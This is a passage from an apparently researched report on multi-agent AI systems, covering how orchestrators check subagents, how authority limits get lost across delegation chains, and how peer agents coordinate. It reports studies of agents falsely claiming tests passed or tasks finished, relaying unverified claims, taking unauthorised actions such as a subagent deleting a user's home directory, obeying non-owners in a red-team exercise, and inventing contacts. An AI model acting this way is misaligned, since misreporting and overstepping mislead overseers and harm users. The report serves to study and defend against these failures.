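| Second agent | Reading the report and the record of the work | Errors that look plausible to both agents |
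| Comparing several answers | Doing the whole task several times | Errors that most of the answers share |

An automatic test is the best choice when a program can check the result directly. *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026) compared agents' reports of completion with the state of the system they were working on. Trusting the reports meant accepting unfinished work in 21 of 56 runs, and in 37 of 56 when the researchers introduced faults. Without introduced faults, checking the system's state at the moment of the report reduced the number from 21 to 1.

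But a passed test supports only claims about what it tested. In one case that Yang and colleagues describe, an agent tested a plugin against a stand-in for the real program and assured the user that it would start normally, but the plugin hung as soon as the user tried it.

Agents also change their work after testing it. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build or improve other agents, six reports on newly built agents contradicted the record. In four of them, the agent said that the code worked or had passed verification, but it had never run the final version. An orchestrator can prevent this by having the harness rerun the tests after the last change. In the same benchmark, agents claimed to have finished the task in all nine unsupported reports, while the record contradicted none of the 21 reports in which they admitted partial work or failure. These numbers are small,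 but they suggest that an orchestrator should check claims of success first.

In mathematics, a proof checker is even stricter than a test. This program accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, so there is no need to trust the agent that wrote the proof. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the user intended.

Having a model read an ordinary proof is much less reliable. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single file containing a flawed proof and asked it to approve or reject the proof. When the model approved it, it restated the flawed step in corrected form without noticing the change. It also certified that every step had a justification, though the flawed step had none. The researchers suggest the model may have recognised a familiar argument instead of checking the one in the file.

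Spot checks usually expose wholesale invention but often miss a few mistakes. Suppose 4 of the subagent's 40 prices are wrong. Checking five prices at random finds at least one of the errors 43% of the time, and checking ten finds one 70% of the time. If the subagent made up half of the prices, five checks expose it 98% of the time. Comparing the harness's record of opened files with the list of files to review takes almost no work, and it would have exposed the agent that read one proof out of 240.

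A second agent can check claims that no simple program can test. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra each report and the record of the work, and asked whether any claims were unfaithful. It caught 60% of the unfaithful claims. When they told it to look for the kinds they had found in earlier cases, it caught 87%, and 91% of its alarms were correct, up from 79%. A checker therefore benefits from a good brief, like any other subagent. It also needs the record, so a harness that keeps only the final summary makes this check much weaker.

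Comparing several answers takes the most work of any method, since each extra answer means doing the whole task again. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes building reliable systems from this redundancy. If three independent answers are each right 85% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time. The gain is smaller in practice because copies of one model often make the same mistakes.

Collecting several attempts at the same task can still help, because models are inconsistent. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 91.3% of general tasks at least once in three attempts but only 75.2% in all three. On the roughly 16% of tasks it solved only some of the time, an orchestrator with all three answers would have had at least one right answer to pick out.

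Extra attempts help little when none of them is right. In *SwarmBench*, Gao and colleagues found that picking the best of several attempts raised GPT-5-mini's score on broad web searches from 6.3 to 17.7. But when the task was to find the cause of software failures, the model's score fell from 1.0 with a single attempt to zero with the best of several.

For some tasks, every way of checking the result takes a lot of work. If the subagent researching regulation reports that no other subsidies exist, confirming this takes a search about as long as the first. No test can establish whether the company should enter the Polish market, and a second agent can only offer another opinion, though the orchestrator can still check the figures behind such a judgement. When checking takes nearly as much work as doing the task, delegating saves little work unless the orchestrator is willing to accept an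 unchecked answer.

### How errors add up

Checking matters more when each step builds on the one before. To estimate its market in Poland, the company might need total heat pump sales, the share of air-to-water models, the share that goes into new houses, an average price, and a growth rate. If each of the five steps is right 95% of the time, the final estimate is right only 77% of the time:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

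If checking catches and repairs four in five errors, the error rate per step falls from 5% to 1%, and the estimate is right 95% of the time:

0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.95

A good checker can realistically catch four in five errors. In the study by Yang and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra caught 60% of the false claims without guidance and 87% with it. If it could also repair every error it caught, all five steps would succeed 90% of the time without guidance and 97% with it.

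The calculation assumes that the steps fail independently and equally often, and that a single error makes the result wrong. It also assumes that the checker fixes every error it catches and never replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Real errors often have a common cause. If one misreading of the brief caused all of them, the five steps would fail together, and the estimate would be right 95% of the time without any check. But a checker that misread the brief in the same way would catch none of these errors.

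Checking total sales before other steps use them makes an error there easier to find and repair. One check at the end would also bring the success rate to 95% if it caught and repaired four in five wrong estimates. In practice, though, an early error is hard to recognise in the final number, and repairing it means redoing every step that depends on it.

### Failures in agent teams since 2025

Weak checking was already a problem in early agent teams. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied seven systems of the time, including ChatDev, in which agents play the roles of a software company, on more than 200 tasks. Six expert annotators read records of the agents' work and built a list of 14 kinds of failure in three classes. A language model then applied the list to a larger collection of about 1,600 records.

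| Class | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Ignoring the task's requirements, repeating steps, not knowing when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Ignoring another agent's input, withholding information |
| Verification | 24% | Stopping too early, checking only part of the work, approving a wrong result |

Several of the systems had an agent that checked the work, but its checks were often superficial. It might confirm that a program compiled without testing whether the program did what the user wanted. In one system, adding a check against the overall objective improved task success by 15.6%. Cemri and colleagues conjectured that better models alone would not eliminate these failures, because a badly organised team can fail even when its members are capable.

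Later researchers have applied the same list to newer models. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) found that agents using Gemini 3 Flash approved erroneous output in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. Kimi K2 and GPT-OSS-120B showed similar gaps. These gaps do not prove that bad checking caused the failures, since successful runs contain fewer errors to approve.

*Ask Your Advisor* (2026) studied agents that consult stronger models and found that verification failures remained common on real software problems. The agents often ignored advice if something else had decided when they should consult.

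Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6, in more than 2,500 runs. They found no case of an agent going back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. One lead agent accepted website quotations sent by a peer and wrote "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" without opening any of the pages. Agents ran checks only when the task's rules enforced them. These agents worked for different principals and could not open each other's files, so checking was harder for them than for an orchestrator with its own subagents.

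Orchestrators sometimes check their subagents' work. In one review that Smyth and colleagues describe, Claude Fable 5 reported that it had independently verified its subagent's main findings, including the disabled fraud alarm. But the same researchers quote Anthropic as acknowledging that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". Anthropic reports that a later model, Mythos 5.1, is less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it has completed a task.

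None of these studies reruns the 2025 systems with current models, so they cannot show how much rarer the old failures have become. But they support part of the conjecture, because verification failures have persisted in much stronger models.

### Merging the results

Even if every subagent does sound work, the orchestrator still has to combine their results into one answer. Models scored poorly on this in *SwarmBench*, especially on long surveys and broad web searches, where the answer consists of many partial results.

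Overlapping results are useful if they come from separate evidence. If the subagents researching market size and regulation both report that a subsidy covers 40% of the price, the orchestrator should check their sources. Two ministry documents would support the figure better than one. If both subagents read the same news article, the orchestrator has only one piece of evidence and should keep the figure once, with its source.

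When results conflict, the orchestrator should first check whether they describe the same thing. If one subagent reports 60,000 heat pumps sold in a year and another reports 45,000 installed, both can be right, and averaging them to 52,500 would give neither the number sold nor the number installed.

If the two figures really contradict each other, the orchestrator has to compare the evidence behind them. The more confident report is not necessarily the better one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. A new subagent with a narrow brief, such as finding out which year each figure covers, can often resolve the contradiction. If it can't, the final report should give both figures and explain the disagreement.

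Letting agents discuss a conflict until they agree has its own risks. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three cases in which groups of agents estimated probabilities. In one, a correct minority view disappeared while the agents criticised each other's answers. In another, the group drifted towards the midpoint of its members' estimates. In the third, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

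*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues that checking each component cannot replace checking the whole system, because parts that work separately can fail together. Two changes to a program may each pass their tests but break the program when combined, so the orchestrator should run the tests again after merging them. In the market report, it should confirm that all prices use the same currency and tax basis. It should also check the final text against the three subagents' reports to make sure every important finding is included.

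### When a subagent fails

Sometimes a run returns nothing to merge. In the overclaiming study, 8 of the 200 runs with DeepSeek and Qwen models at first ended without a review, some with a message that work was still under way. The researchers restarted each of them once, and all eight then produced a review.

Trying again is therefore a reasonable first response, but before doing so the orchestrator must find out what the subagent has already done. If the subagent had permission to buy the €6,000 sales figures and stopped responding halfway through, a replacement with the same brief might buy them again.

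An empty result can also be either a finding or a failure. A subagent that reports "I found no subsidies" may have searched the ministry's website, or the website may not have loaded. Subagents can be wrong about what they can do, too. In one of the runs that Shekkizhar and colleagues studied, an agent reported that it had no web access because its browser tool was off, although it could have fetched pages with a script. The other agents believed it and stopped trying.

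Lead agents in the same study often submitted their work before the agents they had contacted replied, especially in larger teams. Others kept asking an agent for help despite repeated notices that it was unavailable. An orchestrator can avoid both mistakes by keeping a list of outstanding tasks and limiting how long it waits and how often it retries. The system in *When the Consumer Is an Agent* allows up to three rounds of recovery within about two minutes, then marks the task as unverified.

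If a second attempt fails for the same reason, the orchestrator should rewrite the brief, choose a helper with different tools or do the task itself. Agents often fail to do this. In *Claw-Eval*, among cases where a model failed a task on all three attempts, 8% involved a tool error that the model never got past. In another 17%, the model gave up with required steps untried or reported an action it had not taken.

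If nothing works, the orchestrator has to decide whether the rest of the report is still useful. It answers to the employee for the whole report, so it should state there that the subsidy figures are missing, how it tried to get them, and how much the recommendation depends on them.

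## Passing on authority and responsibility

The orchestrator can answer for the whole market report only if it controls what its subagents may do in the company's name. Even a good description of the work may not settle what they are allowed to do, so each task must also come with permissions, limits on those permissions, the work's purpose, and a clear rule about who answers for the result.

Permission is different from ability. If the harness gives every subagent the company's payment tool, each one can spend money, even if nobody has agreed to it. A limit marks where a permission ends, such as a certain sum or a point where the agent must ask. Knowing the purpose of a task helps a subagent in situations nobody foresaw. For example, if it knows the employee has to decide next week, it won't order a dataset that arrives in a month.

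### How a limit gets lost

Suppose the employee gives a task to agent A, the orchestrator. A passes it to B, the subagent researching market size, and B starts another subagent, C, to deal with the publisher of the sales figures.

| Link | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Employee to A | Find out what reliable sales figures for Poland cost. Don't buy anything yet, because I share the €10,000 budget with a colleague. |
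| A to B | Get reliable sales figures for Poland. There is a budget of €10,000. |
| B to C | Order the Polish sales figures from the publisher and send me the file. |

C spends €6,000 that the employee had not released. A widened the permission when it presented a shared budget as money B could use. The intent also became less clear, since the employee wanted a price to discuss with the colleague, and C did not know about the discussion or the colleague. When the employee complains, C can point to B's order, B to the budget it received, and A to never having told anyone to buy. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this the transitive delegation problem, in which a properly identified agent takes the final action, but that action is no longer connected to what the user authorised.

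Limits get lost this way even when nobody is attacking the system. In *MasDrift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 600 office tasks in which the user reserved certain actions for later approval. For example, an agent might have to draft a referral letter but wait for approval before faxing it, even though it had a tool for faxing. They tested five models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, alone, in networks of two to eight peers, and in hierarchies where supervisors divided the work and only the agents at the bottom used the tools.

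| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Tasks with an unauthorised action |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 85.1% | 0.4% |
| Peers | 86.1% | 0.7% |
| One level of supervisors | 93.9% | 2.7% |
| Two levels | 98.1% | 11.7% |
| Three levels | 98.6% | 19.8% |

Hierarchies finished more of the work than networks of peers but overstepped far more often. Xu and colleagues attribute the overstepping to restatement, since a worker in a hierarchy acts on a supervisor's version of the user's request, while a peer that receives the request acts on the user's own words. The number of agents does not explain the difference, because networks of eight peers overstepped less than 1% of the time.

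When a limit was lost, this happened at the first handoff more than 70% of the time, however deep the hierarchy was. Extra levels mainly gave agents more chances to break a limit that had already disappeared. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the limit weakened or vanished in 44.7% of tasks, but all-Sol hierarchies took unauthorised actions in only 1.0%. When Sol supervised and the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano did the work, the rate was 24.9%, compared with about 9% when Nano filled every role. This is concerning because pairing a strong orchestrator with cheap helpers is a common way to save money. The figures for lost limits are approximate, since a language model judged them and missed about one in six of the cases that people had identified. Unauthorised actions were counted using fixed rules.

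Xu and colleagues also describe a real case from July 2026. A user asked a Codex agent running GPT-5.6 Sol to clean up one project directory, and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI confirmed the behaviour and traced it to an agent with full access to the file system, which the request had not authorised.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses simple arithmetic to show how such risks grow. If each handoff has an 8% chance of widening a permission, the chance that this happens at least once in k handoffs is

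1 − 0.92^k

which gives 22% for three handoffs and 49% for eight. A check that refuses 95% of attempts to widen a permission cuts the figure for eight handoffs to about 3%. But the same model includes a separate chance that an agent reinterprets the goal without exceeding its permissions. This reaches 34% after eight handoffs, and no permission check reduces it. All these rates are illustrative, and the concentration of losses at the first handoff in *MasDrift* suggests that real handoffs are not equally risky.

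### The framework of Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero

Tomašev and colleagues designed their framework for a future in which agents hire other agents across the internet. It has five requirements. A delegating agent should keep assessing what its helpers can currently do, and change the plan or the helper when conditions change. The work should leave records of who did what. Agents should find each other and agree on terms through markets, and the failure of a few agents should not cause the rest to fail.

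Under this framework, the delegating agent first splits the task until each piece is small enough for someone to verify. Helpers then bid for the pieces. The contract with the winner sets out the permissions, the progress reports and the evidence that will count as completion. Payment is held back until the result passes verification. The helper also receives a signed receipt, which adds to its reputation and so affects how much authority it gets next time.

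Responsibility moves up the chain one link at a time. A has no agreement with C, so B must check C's work, pass on a signed record of the check, and answer to A for the work even if C is at fault. The user can hardly follow all of this in a long chain, so Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either accept liability for everything that happens further down or stop and ask the human for new authority. With a firebreak at A, the employee would have heard about the order before it went out.

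How much authority a helper should receive depends on the task, especially its verifiability, reversibility and criticality. Verifiability is how easily someone can check the result. An unfamiliar helper is good enough if the check is easy and conclusive, but a task that is hard to check needs a trusted helper or close supervision. Reversibility is how far the effects can be undone. Sending an email, for example, is harder to undo than drafting one. Criticality is how serious a failure would be.

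Tomašev and colleagues would let agents hold standing permissions for routine work that is easy to undo. For critical work, an agent would receive a permission only when needed and only for the duration of the task, often after a human has approved. If a reversible task fails, the delegating agent can automatically hand it to another helper, but if a critical and irreversible task fails, the delegating agent must stop or call a human.

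In the market report, any subagent could have a standing permission to read price lists. Trying to estimate the market size is also harmless, but the result is hard to verify, so B can search freely as long as it is a trusted helper and documents its sources. Ordering the sales figures requires a permission, approved by the employee, for a single purchase of at most €6,000 from one publisher. When B passes work to C, it should hand over only the part of its permissions that C's task requires. Security researchers call this attenuation.

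### Lessons from human organisations

Tomašev and colleagues borrow several ideas from economics and management research, and each implies something a model should be able to do.

The principal-agent problem arises when someone works for another person but has different aims and can hide information. Tomašev and colleagues think most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda. An agent can still exploit a badly stated goal. For example, an agent asked to collect as many prices as possible may fill the table with old ones. A delegating model therefore has to anticipate how a helper could follow the wording of a brief but miss its point, and the helper has to report facts that make its own work look worse.

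Managers can supervise only so many people well, a limit known as the span of control. An orchestrator needs to judge realistically how many subagents' work it can check, and it should start fewer when mistakes would be serious. The same applies to humans who oversee agents.

The term "authority gradient" comes from aviation, where a large gap in rank or experience between crew members can keep them from communicating properly. The senior person may overestimate what the junior one knows and give incomplete instructions, or the junior person may notice a mistake and stay silent. Among AI agents, an orchestrator has to recognise what a weaker subagent lacks, and the subagent has to object to a bad instruction even though models tend to agree with whoever instructs them.

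The zone of indifference is the range of instructions a worker carries out without questioning them. Tomasev and Yadav (2026), in *How agents can delegate better*, trace the term to a 1938 book by the American executive Chester Barnard. For a model, this zone includes almost everything that its safety training and instructions do not forbid, so each agent in a chain might pass on a slightly wrong instruction without questioning it. B's order to C to buy market data falls within the zone, since companies buy such data every day. But the sum is large and C's brief mentions no approval, so C should still ask B whether the employee has approved the purchase.

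An agent that asks about everything is little help, and people who receive constant requests start approving them without reading them. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want agents to ask more when the situation is uncertain or the stakes are high, and otherwise to proceed without interrupting anyone.

### Tests of these ideas

Tomašev and colleagues propose the framework but report no experiments on it. Google has since presented it to business customers in the article by Tomasev and Yadav, also without testing it. *AESP* (2026) calls the framework conceptual and matches its parts to mechanisms in a payment protocol for agents. This indicates how developers might build the framework, but not whether it would make delegation safer. Other researchers have tested some of the underlying ideas separately.

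*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested whether models become more careful when an action is irreversible or the stakes are high. Ten models judged 156 short scenarios, many of them in pairs meant to differ in only one feature, such as moving a file to the trash or deleting it permanently. Depending on the model, they chose to go ahead 17 to 63 percentage points less often when the action was irreversible, and 0 to 65 points less often when the stakes were higher. These figures are rough because 13 of the 24 pairs also differed in some other way.

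All ten models also asked for permission less often when carrying out tasks than when judging proposed actions. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask 47.5% of the time when judging an action, but stopped to ask the user in only 4.2% of runs when it did the same tasks with tools. The two settings differed in several ways, so Pochampally could not identify the cause.

The three models that Pochampally tested were right at least 97% of the time when a written policy settled what to do. The hard cases are those where an action is possible and looks harmless, but nobody has said whether it is allowed. The three students who supplied the human answers for *DelegationBench* often disagreed about such cases.

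*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) counts every action outside the user's authorisation as a failure, even when it does no harm, because it reduces the user's control. Its 286 tasks come from 44 real cases of agents exceeding their authority. According to Pochampally's summary, agents overstepped in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs, more often under ordinary pressure to finish the job than when someone had planted malicious instructions. Agents that asked the user before acting overstepped less.

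In *MasDrift*, Xu and colleagues tested one form of attenuation, in which agents passed a list of permissions down the chain and each agent could narrow the list but never widen it. This stopped all unauthorised actions, but it also blocked up to 54.5% of the tool calls the tasks required and reduced completion by up to 36 percentage points. The delegating agents removed too many permissions because they could not foresee which ones the work further down the chain would need.

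The alternative was to check every tool call against the user's original request, wherever in the chain the call came from. This blocked at most 3.5% of required calls and reduced unauthorised actions with every combination of models, though it did not eliminate them. The harness automatically approved all requests for confirmation, so a user who read them might have stopped more unauthorised actions. The comparison is evidence against letting agents decide how far to narrow a permission. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), the software around the agents calculates the limits instead, giving each agent only the permissions that both the previous link in the chain and its own role allow.

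### Proving for whom an agent acts

So far, every check has taken place inside the employee's own system. The publisher of the sales figures sees only a message from an agent that claims to represent a heating company. *Position* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) argues that such outsiders must be able to verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that it acts for a particular person, and that this person has permitted the action. The paper calls this authenticated delegation.

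The design extends two standards already used across much of the web. OAuth 2.0 lets a person give one service limited access to their account at another, as when a scheduling app reads someone's calendar. OpenID Connect adds proof of who the person is. The employee logs in with an identity provider and registers the agent there, then issues a delegation token, a signed digital document that names the agent and lists what it may do. The agent presents the token to the publisher, which checks it with the identity provider. If the token covers price enquiries but not purchases, the publisher can refuse C's order, whatever B told C.

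A token also protects better than an instruction in the context. If a user pastes credit card details into the conversation and tells the agent to stay within the budget, the limit depends on the model's reliability and resistance to manipulation. South and colleagues would instead leave the card with the booking service, which enforces a spending limit itself.

Without verification, agents tend to rely on labels. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian et al., 2026) found that the model name a subagent displays, which may be false, influences how much authority an orchestrator gives it.

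Several protocols provide parts of such a system. Tomašev and colleagues assessed four in February 2026.

| Protocol | What it provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | A standard connection to tools and data | Which uses of a tool a subagent may make, and who is liable |
| Agent2Agent (A2A) | A way to find other agents and give them tasks | Whether a task marked as complete is really done |
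| Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | Signed proof that an agent may spend up to a set amount | Whether the work it pays for is any good |
| Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) | A common process for buying, with proof that the buyer authorised payment | Work that is not a purchase |

AP2 and UCP come closest to authenticated delegation, but only for payments. *Delegation Without Trust* (September 2026) checked nine identity and delegation standards against a list of requirements, and also examined MCP's authorisation rules and three popular toolkits for building agents. It found gaps in the standards themselves as well as in the toolkits' default settings.

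Newer designs cover whole chains of delegation. In *AGENTCAP* (2026), each agent signs the permission it passes on, and the system checks every signature and limit back to the start before it accepts an action. If anyone has revoked a permission in the chain, the chain is invalid. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* finds early agreement on such principles but no settled way to express a task's scope that machines can apply precisely and users can understand. Until there is one, a model has to work out what a user's sentence permits.

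### Requests from people who are not the principal

Even a perfect identity check helps only if the agent treats its principal differently from everyone else. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says that an orchestrator acts as the user for its subagents. A subagent should therefore treat the orchestrator's brief as an instruction, while the orchestrator should treat what the subagent sends back only as information. Claude should also be warier of an unverified message that would loosen a restriction than of one that asks for more caution. C could therefore obey an unsigned note telling it to hold the order, but should question one telling it to go ahead.

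Deployed agents have not always kept to such distinctions. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, reports that in February 2026 twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make six agents misbehave. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an owner, an email account, access to a chat server, and wide control over its own virtual machine. Some followed requests from people other than their owners, disclosed sensitive information, and spread unsafe practices to other agents.

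In one case, a researcher who did not own the agent asked it to keep a secret and later to delete the email containing it. The agent had no tool for deleting emails. After further pressure, it disabled its own email client and lost access to its mail, without reliably confirming that the secret was gone. It had asked for confirmation first, but from the researcher instead of its owner.

These case studies give no failure rates. The participants were looking for weaknesses, some of their attempts failed, and the setup ignored the guidance for the software, which advises against giving untrusted people direct access to an agent. Developers have since released stronger models. Still, the email case shows that when an agent asks before taking a drastic step, as agents are advised to do, the question has to reach the person with the authority to answer it.

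### Software, law or judgement

Much of this section could suggest that permissions belong in software and liability in contracts and courts, and that a model needs no special ability to handle either. A company protects its bank account with payment limits that the bank enforces, rather than relying on its staff's good judgement. Similarly, a token without permission to buy would have stopped C from buying anything, however badly it had understood its task. *MasDrift* shows that an outside check can prevent many violations that agents would otherwise commit.

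This view is right about enforcement. It is also right about liability, since an agent has no money of its own to pay for damage. Shapira and colleagues use "responsibility" to mean the responsibility of people and institutions. A model can at most keep that responsibility traceable, by recording who authorised what and reporting when it has exceeded its authority.

But software can enforce a limit only after someone has turned the employee's words into a rule. In *MasDrift*, a language model did this by reading the request and deciding for each tool whether the agents could use it immediately, after approval, or never. The check was independent of the agents doing the work, but it still depended on a model's judgement of what the user meant.

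Permissions also do little to control how an agent uses them. *DelegateGuard* (2026) proves that if outsiders can see what an allowed recipient receives, a monitor that ignores both the content and the amount of what an agent sends cannot prevent leaks to that recipient. If C may email the publisher to ask for a price, its permissions will not stop it from mentioning that the company has €10,000 to spend.

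## Working with peers on a shared goal

In the chain from the employee to agent C, each agent got its task from the one above it. Suppose the employee instead starts three agents at once, asks them all for the same market report, gives them a shared folder and a group chat, and puts none in charge. All three want a good report, so they have nothing to bargain over, but they still have to divide the work and decide which of each other's findings to believe. They are probably copies of one model, so they also have to avoid all making the same choice.

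### Sharing the work

Anthropic tested how well agents share a job whose parts depend on each other. It had swarms of 10 to 80 agents build a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the swarm shared a forum and a code repository. Every swarm ran for 12 hours on one of five models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview.

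Each swarm also received one of three prompts. The first told the agents to form teams and work together. The second named the teams they should form, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing. The third made one agent the CEO and told the others to take assignments from it. The choice of prompt made little difference, and all the games were bad. They did not run at a speed suited to people, and their interfaces were hard to understand.

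The models did differ in how they worked together, which Anthropic measured in two ways. The first is the share of pull requests merged by the end. A pull request is an agent's proposed change to the game, which becomes part of the main version once someone merges it.

The second measure, code sharing, is the proportion of an agent's files that other agents wrote. It gives more weight to files in which the agent wrote a larger part. Suppose an agent wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another. The others' shares are 10% and 90%, and the weighted average is

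0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 90% = 18%

An agent that wrote half of each file would score 50%, so a few small edits to other agents' files do not make an agent look collaborative.

Larger swarms merged a smaller share of their pull requests, and the share fell steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In swarms of 80, these two models opened 876 and 980 pull requests but closed few of them. The agents often made conflicting changes and then abandoned them.

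Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes but hardly worked together. The typical agent stayed in files that it had written almost entirely itself. Two changes conflict only when they alter the same part of a file in different ways, and someone then has to understand both and write a version that keeps both. Agents that stay in their own files avoid this work, so a high merge rate alone is weak evidence of coordination.

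It often makes sense for each agent to work in its own files, just as it usually helps when an orchestrator divides a job into parts that barely overlap. But if the agents are building a game, its map, combat and saved progress have to work together, and when they don't, an agent has to change something another agent wrote.

Of the five models, only Sonnet 5 merged most of its changes while also working on shared files, though its level of sharing was high only compared with the others. Sonnet 5 was the newest, but Mythos Preview belongs to a more capable class, so this ability does not simply follow from general capability. The ability also did not lead to a good game. Anthropic's agents had less trouble searching as a swarm for software vulnerabilities, a task where one agent missing something does not damage another's work.

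### Pairs of programmers

The games were all poor, so the experiment shows little about how coordination affects the quality of the result. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) measured this with 652 programming tasks based on 12 open-source libraries. Two agents each had to add one feature to the same program. They worked in separate copies of the code and could message each other at any time. The features were compatible but usually required changes to overlapping code. A pair succeeded only if the merged program passed the tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent built both features.

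| Model | One agent builds both features | Two agents build one each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% |

Pairs of the three strongest models succeeded only about half as often as one agent doing all the work, even though each agent in a pair had half as much to build. Pairs of human developers solved nine in ten tasks under the same constraints, compared with three in ten for agents. Even on tasks where each agent could build its own feature, the best models failed about half the time as a pair, so difficult programming cannot explain most of the gap. In a smaller test on 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

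The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, but pairs that could send messages did no better overall than pairs that could not. Messages did reduce conflicts between edits. When an agent stated a plan in its first turn, the conflict rate was 29.4%, compared with 51.5% otherwise.

The agents were better at agreeing on where each would edit than on what the code should do. In one case, two agents correctly divided the lines of code between them but never discussed which values their features should use, and the result failed. Similarly, two agents could agree on who writes which chapter of the market report while one assumes the company will enter Poland next year and the other that it will take five years.

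Khatua and colleagues read through 50 failures to find the causes. In 42%, an agent had clearly explained what it was doing, but its partner carried on as if it had not. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) quotes such a case. One agent warned that if its partner also added a certain block of code, their versions would conflict. The partner acknowledged the warning and added the block anyway.

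In another 32%, an agent broke a promise. One agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported it finished, but the check was missing from the merged program. Its partner had relied on the report because it could not see the first agent's copy of the code. In the remaining 26%, agents failed to communicate, for example by not answering a direct question.

Khatua and colleagues suspect that training contributes to the problem, though they did not test this explanation. A model learns to be wary of claims it cannot verify, which is useful when a user tries to mislead it. But it also cannot verify a partner's work in a separate copy until someone merges it. The researchers suggest that partners back up their promises by pasting the relevant code into their messages, where the other agent can check it.

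*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, on a similar problem. Two developers each ask their own agent for a change to the same program, without consulting each other. In some cases, the two changes have to fit together, such as when one agent writes a function that the other's code will use. In others, both agents have to change the same code, and the obvious solutions clash. In every case, a single program can satisfy both developers.

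| Arrangement | Changes that must fit together | Changes that clash |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 86% | 62% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 77% | 54% |
| Two agents at once, unaware of each other | 57% | 16% |
| Two agents at once, aware of each other | 60% | 26% |
| The same, with messages | 63% | 20% |
| The same, with messages at set points | 71% | 22% |
| The same, with messages and both requests | 83% | 56% |

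Knowing about a partner and being able to message it made little difference on clashing changes. Results improved greatly when each agent also received its partner's full request. The agents in the other rows with messages could have asked for it. The comparison is not exact, because the agents in the last row were also told to solve both tasks together, and on clashing changes they used 2.7 times as many tokens as a single agent.

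The agents' messages were usually about the right topics. The agents failed because they read the messages too late or not at all, or because they agreed on a design and then did not carry it out. Sometimes each agent left the merging to the other.

Taking turns was far more successful and cost only 12% to 18% more than using a single agent. This is practical with two agents, but with a hundred, each might have to wait for 99 others. The second agent also sometimes destroyed the first one's work. This happened in 30% of handoffs when the agents could see the edit history, compared with 15% when they couldn't. In the records, agents appeared to treat edits marked as someone else's as failed attempts at their own task and replace them. Without the history, they sometimes took the same code for an established part of the program and built on it.

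### The AI Village

These experiments end after minutes or hours, but the AI Village, a project of the charity AI Digest, has kept a group of agents running every weekday since April 2025. In *How the AI Village works*, Binksmith explains that models from several developers each have a computer and an email account, and share a group chat. They usually receive a new goal every week, such as organising an event, and the staff rarely intervene. After every 40 actions, an agent writes down what it wants to remember and starts again with only its notes and the latest messages.

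The Village began with four agents working two hours a day. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, an outside observer's account, describes 27 agents working eight hours a day. The Village is not a controlled experiment. It usually has only one copy of each model, so a model's odd habits may come from its notes rather than its training.

Sharing information has both helped and harmed agents working together. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts for an event. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reports that the other agents went along with it and the group lost more than eight hours. In a contest to win as many computer games as possible, agents announced which games they were beating. Others switched to those games and scored higher than they would have alone.

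The staff also gave some of the Village's goals to a single agent, which was typically about as effective as the whole group. Tekofsky mentions only a few such trials, but their results fit those from *CooperBench*.

Kozobarich describes agents that rarely restrain each other. When the group discussed what it could ask people to do in the physical world, one agent suggested a scavenger hunt. Within five minutes, the others had praised the idea and added time capsules, environmental sensors, a dashboard and activities across 24 time zones. Each addition was reasonable given the previous ones, but together they made the project impossible. In a group without a leader, every member has to be willing to object when a plan grows too large.

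The agents also wrote guides for newcomers without telling them where to find the guides, and recorded lessons that they later had to learn again. They could search the Village's history but rarely used it.

### Judging what peers say

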